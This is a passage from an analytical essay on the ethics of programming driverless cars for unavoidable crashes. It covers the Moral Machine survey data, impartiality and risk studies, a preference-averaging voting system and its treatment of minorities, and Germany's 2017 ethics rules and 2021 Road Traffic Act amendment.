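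The reply's main new evidence comes from a page of the Moral Machine's optional survey that had one slider for each factor. The age slider ran from a baby to an elderly person, and players who wanted equal treatment could leave it in the middle or drag it there. No text described the midpoint, so the words "kill" and "equally" could not influence players' answers. Awad and colleagues analysed the sliders of the 585,531 players who had moved at least one, more than 99 per cent of those who saw the page.

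For four factors (species, number, age and obeying the law), the most common slider position was on the side players had favoured in the dilemmas. For another four (gender, fitness, passengers versus pedestrians, and swerving), it was the midpoint, which meant equal treatment and fits players' weak preferences in the dilemmas. The results differed only for social status, where players had spared high-status characters in the dilemmas but mostly set the slider to equality. Awad and colleagues suggest that the dilemmas may have revealed an implicit bias, and that players would probably be unhappy if cars acted on it.

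The website started each slider at a rough estimate of the player's preference, based on the choices she had just made, rather than in the middle. This invites anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first value one sees. Suppose the age slider runs from −100 for always saving the old to 100 for always saving the young, and a player who believes in equality finds hers at 80. She drags it towards the middle but stops at 40 because that already feels like a big correction, so the website would record her as favouring the young.

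Although 99 per cent of players moved at least one slider, far fewer moved some of the individual sliders. The number who moved a given slider ranged from 190,862 to 581,496, but the text of the reply does not specify which factor each number refers to. For the slider that players moved least, about two thirds of the final positions were the website's own estimates, which were bound to agree with the players' choices because the website had calculated them from those choices.

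Awad and colleagues deal with this by also showing each slider's results for only the players who moved it. They call this a stronger test, and the pattern is the same. The test excludes players who ignored a slider but still includes the woman who stopped at 40. It also selects for people who disagreed with the website's estimate, who may not be typical.

Anchoring is still unlikely to explain all of the results. The status sliders must often have started on the side of high-status characters, because players had spared them in the game, yet the most common final position was the midpoint. Players who wanted equality were evidently able to move the slider there. Anchoring is harder to rule out for age, because the preference in the game was stronger and the sliders presumably started further from the middle. It probably exaggerated the support for sparing the young rather than creating it.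 Starting some players' sliders at random positions would have allowed the effect to be measured, but Awad and colleagues report no such test.

### What a car would do if it treated people equally

Bigman and Gray's third answer, that a car should value everyone equally, does not settle whom the car should hit when it must hit someone. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that "impartiality" is a better name for what people want. They draw on the philosopher Bernard Gert, for whom a choice is impartial if a certain kind of consideration does not influence it. Impartiality in this sense determines what a car should ignore, but the programmer must add a rule for what it should do.

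Suppose the car is heading for a woman and can save her only by swerving into a man. A rule to stay on course is impartial, because it ignores gender, but it gives the woman no chance of survival and puts the man in no danger. If the car chooses at random, each has an even chance of surviving. A random choice between three people and one would give the three no better odds than the one, which may be why some people would want to add a rule about saving more lives. In another of the paper's examples, a car will kill a mother and her child unless it swerves left, killing only the child, or right, killing only the mother. Staying on course is impartial but kills them both, so the sensible rule is to swerve in a random direction.

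To see which rules people accept, Paulo and colleagues gave 102 participants three dilemmas about whom to kill: a man or a woman, a doctor or a homeless person, a child or an elderly person. Each dilemma had three versions, each with a different third answer. The third answer was to stay on course in one version, to choose at random in another, and in the last to alternate between the two kinds of victim from one accident to the next. The alternating answer explicitly mentioned both deaths, so nobody could choose it to avoid the word "killing".

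Averaged over the three rules, 89.5 per cent chose the impartial answer for gender and 73.5 per cent for status, but only 41.2 per cent for age. The other 58.8 per cent chose to save the child. With 102 participants the margin of error is up to about ten points, so it isn't certain that a majority of the public would save the child. But the gap between 41.2 per cent and the 77.3 per cent in Bigman and Gray's first study is much too large to be due to chance. Paulo and colleagues think the wording may explain the gap, since their participants were never asked directly about treating people equally. Their participants hadn't used sliders either, which makes it harder to attribute the preference for the young to anchoring.

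Participants' willingness to choose the impartial answer also depended on the rule it used. They chose it 76.1 per cent of the time when it meant staying on course, 67.0 per cent when it meant choosing at random and 61.1 per cent when it meant alternating. Staying on course had been the weakest of the nine preferences in the Moral Machine. People seem to care little about whether the car swerves when they can decide on other grounds, but find staying on course the most acceptable rule when they want to ignore who the victims are.

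These preferences also bear on the backlash that the Moral Machine's researchers expect if a driverless car sacrifices a child. Paulo and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara found that people were morally outraged by cars programmed to kill a particular group, such as the elderly or the young, even when the group killed was not the one they favoured. Cars that chose at random outraged them less. A manufacturer that programmed its cars to sacrifice pensioners to save children might also face a backlash, including from people who would save the child in a survey.

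### Settled preferences and improvised ones

Awad and colleagues leave open whether the two methods measure one stable set of preferences or bring out different parts of preferences that are "fragmented, inconsistent" and not yet fixed. The results suggest the answer differs by feature.

| Feature | Choices in the Moral Machine | Equal treatment, Bigman and Gray's first study | Equal treatment, their second study | Most common slider position | Impartial rule, Paulo and colleagues |
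|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | weakly for women | 97.9% | 92.6% | equality | 89.5% |
| Status | for high status | most common answer | 84.7% | equality | 73.5% |
| Age | strongly for the young | 77.3% | 61.1% | for the young | 41.2% |
| Obeying the law | for the lawful | most common answer | at most 46.9% | for the lawful | not asked |

When people can say that gender should not count, nearly all do, however the question is worded. The forced choice made people pick somebody when gender was the only thing they could go by, so it did not reveal a hidden wish for cars that favour women.

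The results for status are also fairly consistent, except that the same players ranked people by status in the dilemmas and rejected that ranking on the sliders. Their choices in the dilemmas conflict with the principle of treating people equally, and most people would presumably give up the choices rather than the principle. The slider results are not conclusive evidence of this, because the website never showed players the contradiction and asked them to resolve it, and people may report more egalitarian views than they act on.

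Support for treating people equally regardless of age, by contrast, ranges from about four people in five to two in five, depending on how the survey describes that option. A rule-maker could therefore get either result by choosing the question. Some respondents surely have firm views, but many seem to work out an answer when asked, using whatever the question draws to their attention. In a vote, the wording of the ballot could decide the result. Using the answers as evidence of what is right raises a further problem, because Rawls counts only judgements that people make with confidence. If the majority changes each time the third answer is changed, many respondents probably did not answer with confidence.

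### Risk instead of certain death

All these surveys, with or without a third answer, tell respondents who will die, whereas a real car has to act without knowing the outcome. The Conversation's *What do we want driverless cars to do in unavoidable fatal crashes?* (2018) argues that choices between certain outcomes are therefore of limited help, because they show which victim people would spare but not how strong that preference is. Schuessler's article *The probability problems of the Moral Machine Experiment* is also about probability.

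The strength of a preference matters when the choice is between risks. Suppose a car can either take a 10 per cent risk of killing an infant or a 50 per cent risk of killing a pensioner, and the infant's death counts as *w* times as bad as the pensioner's. The expected harm is 0.1 × *w* if the car endangers the infant and 0.5 if it endangers the pensioner, so the two are equal when *w* is 5. Someone who thinks the infant's death is twice as bad should want the car to endanger the infant, while someone who thinks it is ten times as bad should want it to endanger the pensioner. Both would have saved the infant in the Moral Machine, so their responses would not show this difference.

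Some critics go further and suspect that people judge risky choices in a categorically different way, so that verdicts about choices involving certain death would not apply to risky ones. *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk* (Krügel and Uhl, 2022) tested this with 1,011 Americans, and *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel, 2024) summarises the results. In the standard trolley case, 92 per cent would divert the trolley from five people onto one. When the five had a 1 per cent chance of getting out of the way, 91 per cent would. As that chance rose to 20, 50 and then 80 per cent, support fell gradually to 49 per cent.

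If the five have an 80 per cent chance of escape, leaving the trolley alone kills one person on average (0.2 × 5), the same number as diverting it. Anyone who counts only expected deaths should therefore be indifferent, which fits the respondents' almost even split. But such a person should still divert the trolley when the five have a 50 per cent chance of escape, because leaving it alone would kill 2.5 people on average. Support for diverting it had already declined at 50 per cent, so some respondents must have been weighing something else, perhaps the chance that nobody would die.

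Krügel and Uhl then replaced the trolley with a driverless car passing through a narrowed lane, with five road workers on one side and one on the other. The risk to the single worker was 1 per cent, and the risk to the five ranged from 1 per cent down to 0.2 per cent. The answers were almost the same as for the trolley, with 90 per cent putting the single worker at risk when the probabilities were equal. Introducing risk therefore does not overturn the verdicts for a choice between one life and five. *Beyond killing one to save five* (Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues, 2023) likewise reports that moral judgements are sensitive to the probabilities and the ratio of lives. These studies do not test whether preferences about age or status also survive the introduction of risk.

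Risk may also make people more attached to a default. *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) reports two studies with 1,638 participants, in which the consequences of a manoeuvre were uncertain and sometimes even the probabilities were unknown. Lab Manager's *To Crash or Swerve?* describes the choice as one between braking in lane and swerving. Participants preferred the default of staying in lane. This result is closer to that of Paulo and colleagues, whose participants also favoured staying on course, than to that of the Moral Machine, where this preference was very weak.

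Verdicts can also depend on details that the Moral Machine left out. In another of Krügel's experiments, with 1,138 Americans, one of the car's two options sometimes came with a promise that after a collision the car would stop, call the police and record what had happened. The promise substantially changed which option people chose, even though it did not make the collision less deadly.

Most of a car's decisions about risk do not involve a crash. For example, the further it keeps from a cycle lane, the closer it comes to oncoming traffic. Krügel and Uhl asked 1,807 people in Germany to position a driverless car between two other road users, using a slider with 99 steps. The middle position made a collision least likely, and a follow-up study confirmed that participants understood this. On average, they still moved the car closer to the vehicle with fewer passengers, accepting a higher risk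 of a collision to make a severe one less likely. They did so even when asked to imagine themselves in the driverless car, whereas people in the earlier surveys had been reluctant to buy a car that might sacrifice them. However, positioning a car on a screen has no consequences for the participant, and the risk to the passenger was far smaller than in those surveys.

Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, extended this research to nearly 11,000 people in eight countries and found very similar preferences in all of them. This need not contradict the Moral Machine's three clusters of countries, because the German version of the task varied the number of passengers but not their age or status, which are among the features on which the clusters differed most.

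## A voting system learned from Moral Machine answers

The Moral Machine's researchers advised policymakers to learn what the public prefers without feeling bound by it. Three of them had earlier helped design software in which the public's answers would determine the choice. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes this system, which was built from the website's data and can choose from any set of crash outcomes, including ones no player saw.

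Their starting point is that ethicists have argued for centuries without agreeing on principles that a programmer could write into a car. They propose to aggregate people's opinions instead. The vote is a last resort, which the car consults only if it has no technical way of avoiding the crash and the law doesn't settle what it should do. The method has four steps:

1. Ask many voters to choose between pairs of outcomes.
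2. Use each voter's choices to estimate a preference vector, which is a list of numerical weights, one for each feature of an outcome.
3. Average all the vectors into a single one.
4. In a new dilemma, score each outcome with the averaged weights and choose the one with the highest score.

The first three steps happen in advance because a car could not consult 1.3 million separate models in the split second it has in an emergency. No vehicle is known to use the system. Its designers call their version a proof of concept, and a 2025 revision of *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) still used that term.

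### Fitting a model to each voter

Noothigattu and colleagues had 18,254,285 choices from 1,303,778 voters, or about 14 each. They describe each outcome by 22 features: the number of each of the website's 20 characters, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. The total number of characters is a 23rd feature, but it adds no information to a weighted sum that already includes the 20 counts.

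The model assumes that a voter assigns each outcome a utility, meaning a score for how good or bad it is, and that this score varies a little at random from one occasion to the next:

U(x) = β · x + noise

Here *x* is the list of features of an outcome and β is the voter's preference vector. The product β · x means that each feature is multiplied by its weight and the results are added up. The noise follows a bell curve with a variance of ½. The difference between two scores then has a variance of 1, which gives the probability that the voter prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z*:

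P(x preferred to z) = Φ(β · x − β · z)

The function Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50 per cent, 1 gives 84 per cent, and 2 gives 98 per cent. A computer then searches for the weights that make the voter's actual answers most probable.

Because the formula only adds up weights, it cannot represent every moral view. Someone may blame an adult but not a child for crossing on red, whereas the model gives illegal crossing the same weight whoever is crossing. The website also seldom tested trade-offs such as two pensioners against one child, so the model is based on little evidence about them.

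Fourteen answers are also too few to determine 23 weights, since many different sets of weights will usually fit them equally well. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and their simulations suggest how large it is. They simulated 20 voters with known weights, using ten features per outcome, and checked how often the estimated weights led to the same collective decision as the true ones. The decisions matched 84.3 per cent of the time with 30 choices per voter and 92.4 per cent with 100. When outcomes had 20 features, the figure for 30 choices fell to 74.6 per cent. Moral Machine players made about half as many choices, between outcomes with slightly more features. But there were far more players, so some of the errors will cancel out. In the simulations, doubling the number of voters to 40 raised the 84.3 per cent figure to 89.3 per cent.

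### Learning about individuals from their group

One way to learn more from a few answers is to assume that people in the same country tend to think alike. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), a team that included several of the Moral Machine's researchers, do this in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*. They treat each person's weights as a random draw from a distribution centred on a group norm. Their method estimates the norm and the individual weights together, so one Dane's answers help to estimate other Danes' weights. It also estimates how the weights are correlated. If people who strongly favour babies tend to favour pregnant women too, a player's choice about a baby helps to estimate both weights.

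To test the method, Kim and colleagues fitted the model to each respondent's first eight answers and predicted the other five. The predictions improved as they increased the number of respondents from 4 to 128. A version of the model fitted to each person separately did not improve, because it could not use one person's answers to help predict another's.

The method makes people with unusual views look more typical than they are. If a Dane disagrees with most other Danes and has given only eight answers, the estimate of her views will lie somewhere between her own and theirs. A vote cast for her from that estimate will be more typical than the one she would have cast herself. The method can therefore improve predictions on average while making minorities look smaller than they are, even before anyone combines the votes.

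Kim and colleagues also measured how long 1,727 American players took to answer. Players took longer on dilemmas where the model gave both options similar probabilities. A slow answer could therefore help identify the hesitant judgements that Rawls would exclude, although the player may just have been reading carefully. Kim and colleagues propose using response times in future models, but the voting system does not use them.

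### One average voter

The third step replaces 1.3 million preference vectors with their average. For example, suppose three voters have the following weights, and the car must spare either an executive crossing on red or a homeless man crossing legally.

| Voter | Each person spared | Extra for an executive | Extra for crossing legally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Carl | 2 | 6 | 1 |
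| Average | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Ana and Ben each give 2 points to sparing the executive and 3 to sparing the homeless man. Carl gives the executive 8 points and the homeless man 3. With the averaged weights, the executive gets 4 points and the homeless man 3, so the car spares the executive, even though two of the three voters would have spared the homeless man.

Carl prevails because his preference is stronger. The actual system, however, estimates the strength of a preference largely from how consistent a player's choices are. A player who spares the executive every time gets a larger weight for executives than one who does so two times out of three, whether or not he feels more strongly about it. As a result, people who follow one simple rule, like the two players in the earlier example who always spared the young, have more influence than people who weigh several considerations.

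Different voting rules can produce different winners, so the choice to average voters' preferences needs a justification. Noothigattu and colleagues provide one with a theorem based on swap-dominance. Outcome *a* swap-dominates outcome *b* if every ranking that places *a* above *b* has at least as much support as the same ranking with the two exchanged. They prove that if one outcome swap-dominates all the others, a voting rule will choose it, at least as a joint winner, provided the rule treats all voters alike, treats all outcomes alike, and never penalises an outcome for gaining support. Most familiar rules meet these conditions, including plurality voting and the Borda count. In their model, the outcome with the highest score always swap-dominates the rest, so the car only has to calculate the scores.

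The theorem is correct, but the rankings it covers come from adding noise to the averaged vector, not directly from the 1.3 million voters. In the example, the averaged weights put the executive 1 point ahead, so 84 per cent of the generated rankings favour him and every reasonable voting rule would choose him. A vote among Ana, Ben and Carl would still go against him. The theorem shows that the choice of voting rule doesn't matter after the averaging, but averaging is itself a way of combining votes, and other ways can give different results.

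### What the accuracy figures test

Noothigattu and colleagues checked how much the averaging distorts the result. They drew voters at random, used each voter's fitted model to simulate a ranking of the outcomes, and applied the Borda count to these rankings. They then compared the winner with the winner under the averaged vector. Across 3,000 test dilemmas, the two matched 98.2 per cent of the time with two outcomes and 95.1 per cent with ten.

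The dilemma with Ana, Ben and Carl would be one of the mismatches. Ana's and Ben's models would each produce a ballot for the executive 16 per cent of the time, and Carl's almost always would, so the executive would lose with about 44 per cent of the simulated ballots.

These figures therefore test the third step, not the second. They show that the averaged vector is a good substitute for a vote among the fitted models, but those models may not represent the voters well. Noothigattu and colleagues explain that they could not test this with the method they used for invented voters, because nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would collectively choose in a new dilemma. They could have held back some of each player's answers and tried to predict them, as Kim and colleagues did. The figures also do not measure whether the decisions are morally right, although a reader might assume they do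 from the word "accuracy" in a paper about ethical decisions.

With two outcomes, the Borda count is a majority vote, so the 98.2 per cent figure means that the system nearly always chooses the outcome most simulated ballots favour. Its designers count this as success, but it does little for people who are usually outvoted.

### How often a minority gets its way

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out mathematically what averaging does to a minority. They imagine a population of two groups, each of whose members all have the same preference vector. The vectors all have the same length, so the groups differ only in the direction in which their vectors point. The wider the angle between the two, the more often the groups disagree:

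agreement = (180° − angle) / 180°

The formula can be derived by drawing the difference between two outcomes as an arrow. Each group's preference depends on which side of a line the arrow falls, and that line is perpendicular to the group's vector. The groups disagree when the arrow falls in either of the two wedges between their lines. Each wedge is as wide as the angle between the groups' vectors, because the lines cross at that same angle. If arrows point in every direction equally often, the two wedges contain (2 × angle) / 360° of them, or angle / 180°. Groups whose vectors are 90° apart therefore agree on half of all dilemmas.

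The averaged vector lies somewhere between the two groups' vectors, and the closer it lies to the majority's, the fewer disputes the minority wins:

minority's share of disputes = (angle between average and majority) / (angle between minority and majority)

Suppose 70 per cent of people care only about whether pedestrians are crossing legally, and 30 per cent care only about saving the young. Their vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the first number is the weight for legality and the second is the weight for youth. These vectors are 90 degrees apart. The average vector is (0.7, 0.3), which is arctan(0.3 / 0.7), or 23.2 degrees, from the majority's. The minority therefore wins 23.2 / 90, or about 26 per cent, of the disputes, somewhat less than its 30 per cent share of the population.

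A minority that disagrees more sharply wins a smaller share of the disputed dilemmas. If its vector is at 150 degrees to the majority's, it is (−0.87, 0.5), and the negative number partly cancels the majority's weight for legality. The average is now (0.44, 0.15), which is 18.8 degrees from the majority's vector, so the minority wins 18.8 / 150, or about 12.5 per cent, of the disputed dilemmas. Out of 1,000 dilemmas, the two groups now disagree on 833 instead of 500, but the minority wins 105 instead of 129. A proportional share would have risen from 150 to 250.

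These results look better for averaging when compared with a separate vote on each dilemma, where the larger of the two groups would win every dispute. Averaging takes account of how much is at stake for each side, so the 30 per cent can prevail when two outcomes differ greatly in the victims' ages and hardly at all in legality.

The exact percentages depend on assumptions that real voters and traffic won't satisfy. Feffer and colleagues say that they make each group uniform only to simplify the analysis, and that the problem would remain if opinions within the groups varied. They also assume that differences between outcomes point in every direction equally often, but real crashes would combine some features much more often than others. The assumption that the vectors are equally long matters too, because the voting system does not rescale them. If the minority's weights in the first example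 were twice as large, the average would be (0.7, 0.6), and the minority would win 45 per cent of the disputes. A small group with a very consistent rule could therefore get more than its share at the expense of a larger group with more nuanced views.

### Voters who exaggerate

The discussion so far assumes that everyone reports their preferences honestly, but voters who know how the system works may be able to do better by exaggerating. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always choose a report that gives the average exactly the direction the majority wants, whatever the minority reports.

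In the 90-degree example, the majority can report (0.90, −0.43) instead of (1, 0). Its members pretend that they would rather save the old than the young, although they don't care about age. The average becomes 0.7 × (0.90, −0.43) + 0.3 × (0, 1), or about (0.63, 0). This cancels the minority's weight for youth, so the car follows the majority in every dispute. The minority can't improve its position by changing its report, so the outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

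Feffer and colleagues show that the majority wins every dispute in any such equilibrium where each group settles on a single report. Such an equilibrium does not always exist. If the minority is 30 per cent, none exists once the angle between the groups reaches about 154.6 degrees, because at least one group can then always gain by changing its report.

They also argue informally that the members of a group don't need to conspire, because each person only has to know the size of the groups and the direction of the average, and act in her own interest. This is doubtful for an electorate of a million, where one person's report moves the average by about a millionth and is hardly worth calculating. Moral Machine players also didn't report weights directly, and had little reason to expect their answers to control a car. The danger would be greater if a government announced that it would use the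 answers, since a political campaign or a car company could then tell its supporters how to respond. It would also be greater in a small electorate, where each vote has a noticeable effect.

### A prejudice has a weight like any other

Even if everyone is honest, the average does not depend on why anyone has a particular weight. A vector records only how much a feature sways someone's choices, not whether the reason is a principle or a prejudice. In the table, Carl would let three people die to save one executive. If the column were headed "extra for a child" instead, the calculation would be the same and the car would spare the child, but many people would think that Carl's influence had improved the decision.

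The same weight can also come from different reasons. Kim and colleagues give the example of a player who saves a female doctor rather than an ordinary man, partly because doctors are scarce and improve social welfare. Another player might make the same choice because he looks down on people without a profession. Both get a positive weight for doctors. The first reason could at least be debated as a principle, while the second should not count as evidence of what is right. A system that receives only clicks cannot distinguish between them.

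Noothigattu and colleagues expect averaging to cancel out much of the noise from careless or poorly informed players. They also quote a suggestion by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and others that a system based on many people's moral views might be better than any one person, because it averages out individual mistakes. However, averaging cannot remove a bias that most people share, such as one towards high-status victims.

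The Moral Machine's data may contain such a bias. Players tended to reject ranking people by status when they answered using sliders, but the voting system learned only from their answers to the dilemmas. It may therefore have learned a ranking that many players would not accept as a rule.

### The case for letting the votes decide

Defenders of the system can reply that a car has to do something, and that no agreed moral theory determines what. If a programmer writes the rule alone, it will reflect one person's intuitions instead of a million people's. Noothigattu and colleagues also intend the vote to work alongside principles. Engineers could add legal or ethical principles gradually, as society agrees on them, and the system would use the vote only where those principles give no answer.

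This is a good reason to want a fallback, but it doesn't show that the fallback should be a vote learned from clicks. A rule to stay in lane, or to choose at random, would also produce a decision every time. Both are easier to explain to a victim's family, and neither requires the car to identify executives. The vote needs some advantage over them, such as greater public acceptance or better moral judgement. When Paulo and colleagues offered people impartial rules of this kind, most accepted them for gender and status, so it is far from obvious that the public would accept the vote more readily.

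The designers can better answer the complaint that website visitors are ill-informed by choosing other voters. Some of the designers applied the same general approach with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that must decide which organisations receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, many of whom compared as many as 100 pairs of options. Models of their preferences predicted about 90 per cent of their choices. These voters knew the work, had to live with the results and knew what their answers were for, so they were much more like an electorate than the Moral Machine's players were. But a recipient who votes on where food should go has a stake in the outcome, and so would not be one of Rawls's impartial judges.

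The philosopher Travis LaCroix objects to using dilemmas to find right answers at all. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) argues that philosophers design dilemmas to have no clear solution, so that people will notice which details change their intuitions and look for an explanation. On this view, a system that matches the most common answers only reflects what the surveyed people said, and calling it ethical on that basis treats survey data as a stand-in for moral facts. Someone who thinks there are no moral facts might reply that social acceptance is then the best available target. LaCroix grants this, but objects that researchers often present their results as if they had measured more than social acceptance.

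The researchers' descriptions of the project illustrate this ambiguity. Edmond Awad, the survey's lead author, said in 2018 that its original purpose was purely descriptive, according to LaCroix. He told MIT News that the study was an attempt to understand the moral decisions that driverless cars might face. Yet he, Sohan Dsouza and Iyad Rahwan also helped design the voting system, which was public by 2017. Researchers can consistently collect data for one purpose and later find another, and Noothigattu and colleagues openly say that they did. But using the sample as an electorate requires more justification than using it to describe the website's visitors. Conitzer, whose suggestion about letting models of people vote helped inspire the system, told Inside Science that it was an interesting question who the right people to make such decisions are.

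### Other ways to combine the votes

One alternative to the average is the median, the middle value when the weights are put in order. If the system takes the median of each weight separately, no individual can gain by exaggerating, since someone above the middle doesn't move it by going higher. In the example with Ana, Ben and Carl, the median weight for executives is 0, and the car spares the homeless man. The median protects well against a few people with extreme views, but it doesn't protect a minority. If 70 per cent of people have the vector (1, 0) and 30 per cent have (0, 1), the medians are 1 and 0, and the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. The median would also preserve any prejudice that most voters share. Another version, the geometric median, finds the vector with the smallest total distance to all the others, but people can sometimes manipulate it.

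Random dictatorship, in which the system draws one voter by lot and follows her preferences, solves both problems that Feffer and colleagues identify. Voters have no reason to lie, because a voter's report matters only if she is drawn, and then she will want it to be accurate. A minority of 30 per cent also has a 30 per cent chance of deciding. If the system draws a new voter for each crash, the minority will win about 30 per cent of the disputes in the long run, but if it draws one voter for all cars, the minority will win either all of them or none. Economists have long found the method unattractive because it leaves so much to chance and ignores everyone but the person drawn. It is also odd to let a randomly chosen stranger's prejudices decide who dies when the car could instead choose the victim at random.

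Chandak and colleagues try to give minorities their share of decisions without a lottery by considering many decisions together. If a fixed 51 per cent of voters always agree, an ordinary majority vote gives them every decision. Under a proportional rule, a group that makes up a fifth of the voters and always agrees should get its way at least about a fifth of the time. One of the rules they study can be applied to each decision in turn without information about later ones, as a rule for crashes would have to be.

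The voting rules were tested on the Moral Machine data by fitting a model for each country and giving each model one vote. Where the countries' preferences were not already very similar, the results satisfied the countries more equally than those of a single model trained on the same number of answers from each country. The test counted every country equally, regardless of population.

Proportionality makes more sense for a hiring committee, another of Chandak and colleagues' examples, than for crashes. A department that hired in one field last year can hire in another this year, so every member eventually benefits. A pedestrian who dies because it was the other group's turn gets nothing from the next decision. Two identical crashes could also end differently because of the outcomes of earlier ones. Alternating between victims was also the least popular of the impartial rules that Paulo and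 colleagues tested. Above all, a proportional rule is fair to voters whatever they believe, so if a fifth of them want to rank people by status, it entitles them to some of the decisions.

The remaining option is to remove certain features before the vote. Noothigattu and colleagues ask whether gender and profession should help determine who lives, and they list the choice of features as a limitation of their work. If we delete the column for executives from the table, the executive gets 2 points and the homeless man 3 under the averaged weights, so the car spares the homeless man. Carl still has a vote on everything else. Unlike the other methods, this one deals with a prejudice directly, whether one voter holds it or most do.

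Removing a feature such as social status from the system does not always remove its influence. The website's designers varied status and legality independently, but in a real city the two may be correlated. If homeless people more often had to cross illegally because there was no safe crossing nearby, a car that gave weight to legality would still put them at greater risk, even if it had no data on status. Engineers would need to check the system's decisions as well as its list of features.

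Someone also has to decide which features to remove, because averaging the answers cannot settle that. Surveys that ask about rules instead of crashes, like Bigman and Gray's, can give some guidance on gender and status. Their answers on age depended on the wording, so a legislature or another authorized body has to make that decision.

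## German driverless-car rules and the survey results they contradict

Germany had answered part of this question before the Moral Machine's results came out. In June 2017, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules, three of which deal with unavoidable crashes. The federal transport minister had appointed its fourteen members the year before. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it, and the other members included lawyers, philosophers, managers from Daimler and Volkswagen, a Catholic bishop and the president of the national automobile club. Thirteen of the fourteen were men, so the commission, like the website's visitors, did not represent a cross-section of the public. But its members spent months on the subject, consulted outside experts, tried out experimental cars and had to give reasons for their conclusions.

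### Rules 7, 8 and 9

Rule 7 requires a car to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. The commission knew that the rule could have bad results, for instance if the "property" were a road tanker whose oil then spilled. It kept the rule because engineers can implement it and it should reduce harm in most cases, whereas no car can yet predict all the consequences of hitting a tanker.

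In Rule 8, the commission holds that nobody can standardise choices between one human life and another, or program them in a way that is beyond ethical question. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may decide afterwards that he was not culpable. A programmer would have to make that judgment before the crash, without knowing the circumstances.

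The commission also worries about who makes the choice. In its example, a driver on a hillside road comes upon children playing and must either go over the cliff or risk killing them. A human driver decides for himself whether to accept his own death, but if the manufacturer has programmed the choice, someone else has decided for him, even if the choice is right.

Rule 9 forbids any distinction based on personal features, including age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, though general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Under the same rule, people who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who have no part in them.

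The ban on offsetting and the permission to reduce injuries seem to conflict. The ban comes from a 2006 ruling in which the Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down hijacked airliners. The court held that killing innocent passengers to save other people would treat the passengers as mere instruments. The commission concludes that a car may not sacrifice one person to save several.

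A programmer, however, does not yet know who the victims will be. The commission argues that programming cars to minimise casualties could be in everyone's interest, including that of the people eventually killed, if it lowers the risk to every road user equally. It compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. This is a veil-of-ignorance argument, in which people choose a rule without knowing which of those affected they will be.

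The condition that everyone's risk must fall equally is hard to meet. A rule that spares larger groups helps people who walk in groups more than it helps a woman who always cycles alone, and it may put her in more danger. A rule that spares women fails the condition because it raises the risk for men.

The argument against counting age is weaker than the one against counting gender. Someone born under a rule that spares the young would be safer as a child and less safe as a pensioner, and might welcome the exchange. But the rule still fails the commission's test, because someone who is already 70 when it takes effect gets only the disadvantage. People who could ask for equal treatment distinguished between age and gender in a similar way.

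The commission thought it reasonable to choose the action that leads to the fewest deaths when several people are already in imminent danger, but it reported that it had not reached a full consensus and asked for further study.

### Where the rules and the players disagree

| Players' preference | The German commission's position |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets | Rule 7 agrees |
| More people over fewer | Rule 9 permits general programming to reduce injuries but forbids offsetting victims |
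| The young over the old | Rule 9 forbids it |
| Legal over illegal crossing | No specific rule |
| High status over low | Rule 9 forbids "any distinction" by personal features, though it does not list status |
| The fit over the large | Rule 9 forbids it |
| Women over men | Rule 9 forbids it |
| Pedestrians over passengers | Rule 9 protects people who have no part in creating the risk, but passengers have no general duty to sacrifice themselves |
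| Staying on course over swerving | No specific rule, though the ban on sacrificing people often favours staying on course |

Awad and colleagues compared some of their results with the German commission's rules, and found clear agreement on animals and a clear clash on age. They read rule 9 as leaving open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many, and said the public would strongly support such programming. That claim about public support goes further than their data. The dilemmas about numbers show that players prefer fewer deaths, as the commission does, but not whether players would accept killing someone who was not in danger, which the commission forbids.

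Age was also the first thing an interviewer raised with Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist on the commission, in *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, published by his university, TUM in Munich. The headline is "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies", but a programmer who makes the car ignore age still affects who dies, since more children will be killed than under a rule that spares them. The argument about equal risk is therefore a better defence of the ban than the claim that it avoids a decision.

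### The 2021 law

The federal cabinet adopted an action plan to implement the rules in August 2017, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*, an article by a law firm. A code of ethics binds nobody until a legislature acts. In 2021 the German parliament added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act, which sets the technical requirements for cars that drive without a driver in approved areas. The wording is in the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the federal government's bill. A car must have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

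- The system is designed to prevent and reduce harm.
- If harm to one legally protected interest or another is unavoidable, the system takes their importance into account and gives human life the highest priority.
- If danger to one human life or another is unavoidable, the system does not weight the lives further by personal characteristics.

The second condition corresponds to rule 7 and the third to the first sentence of rule 9. The clause does not repeat the ban on offsetting victims. The number of people in a group is not a personal characteristic, so the clause by itself would not stop a manufacturer from programming a car to spare the larger group, although the constitution might. The third condition also refers to *endangering* lives as well as ending them, so it could apply to choices between risks.

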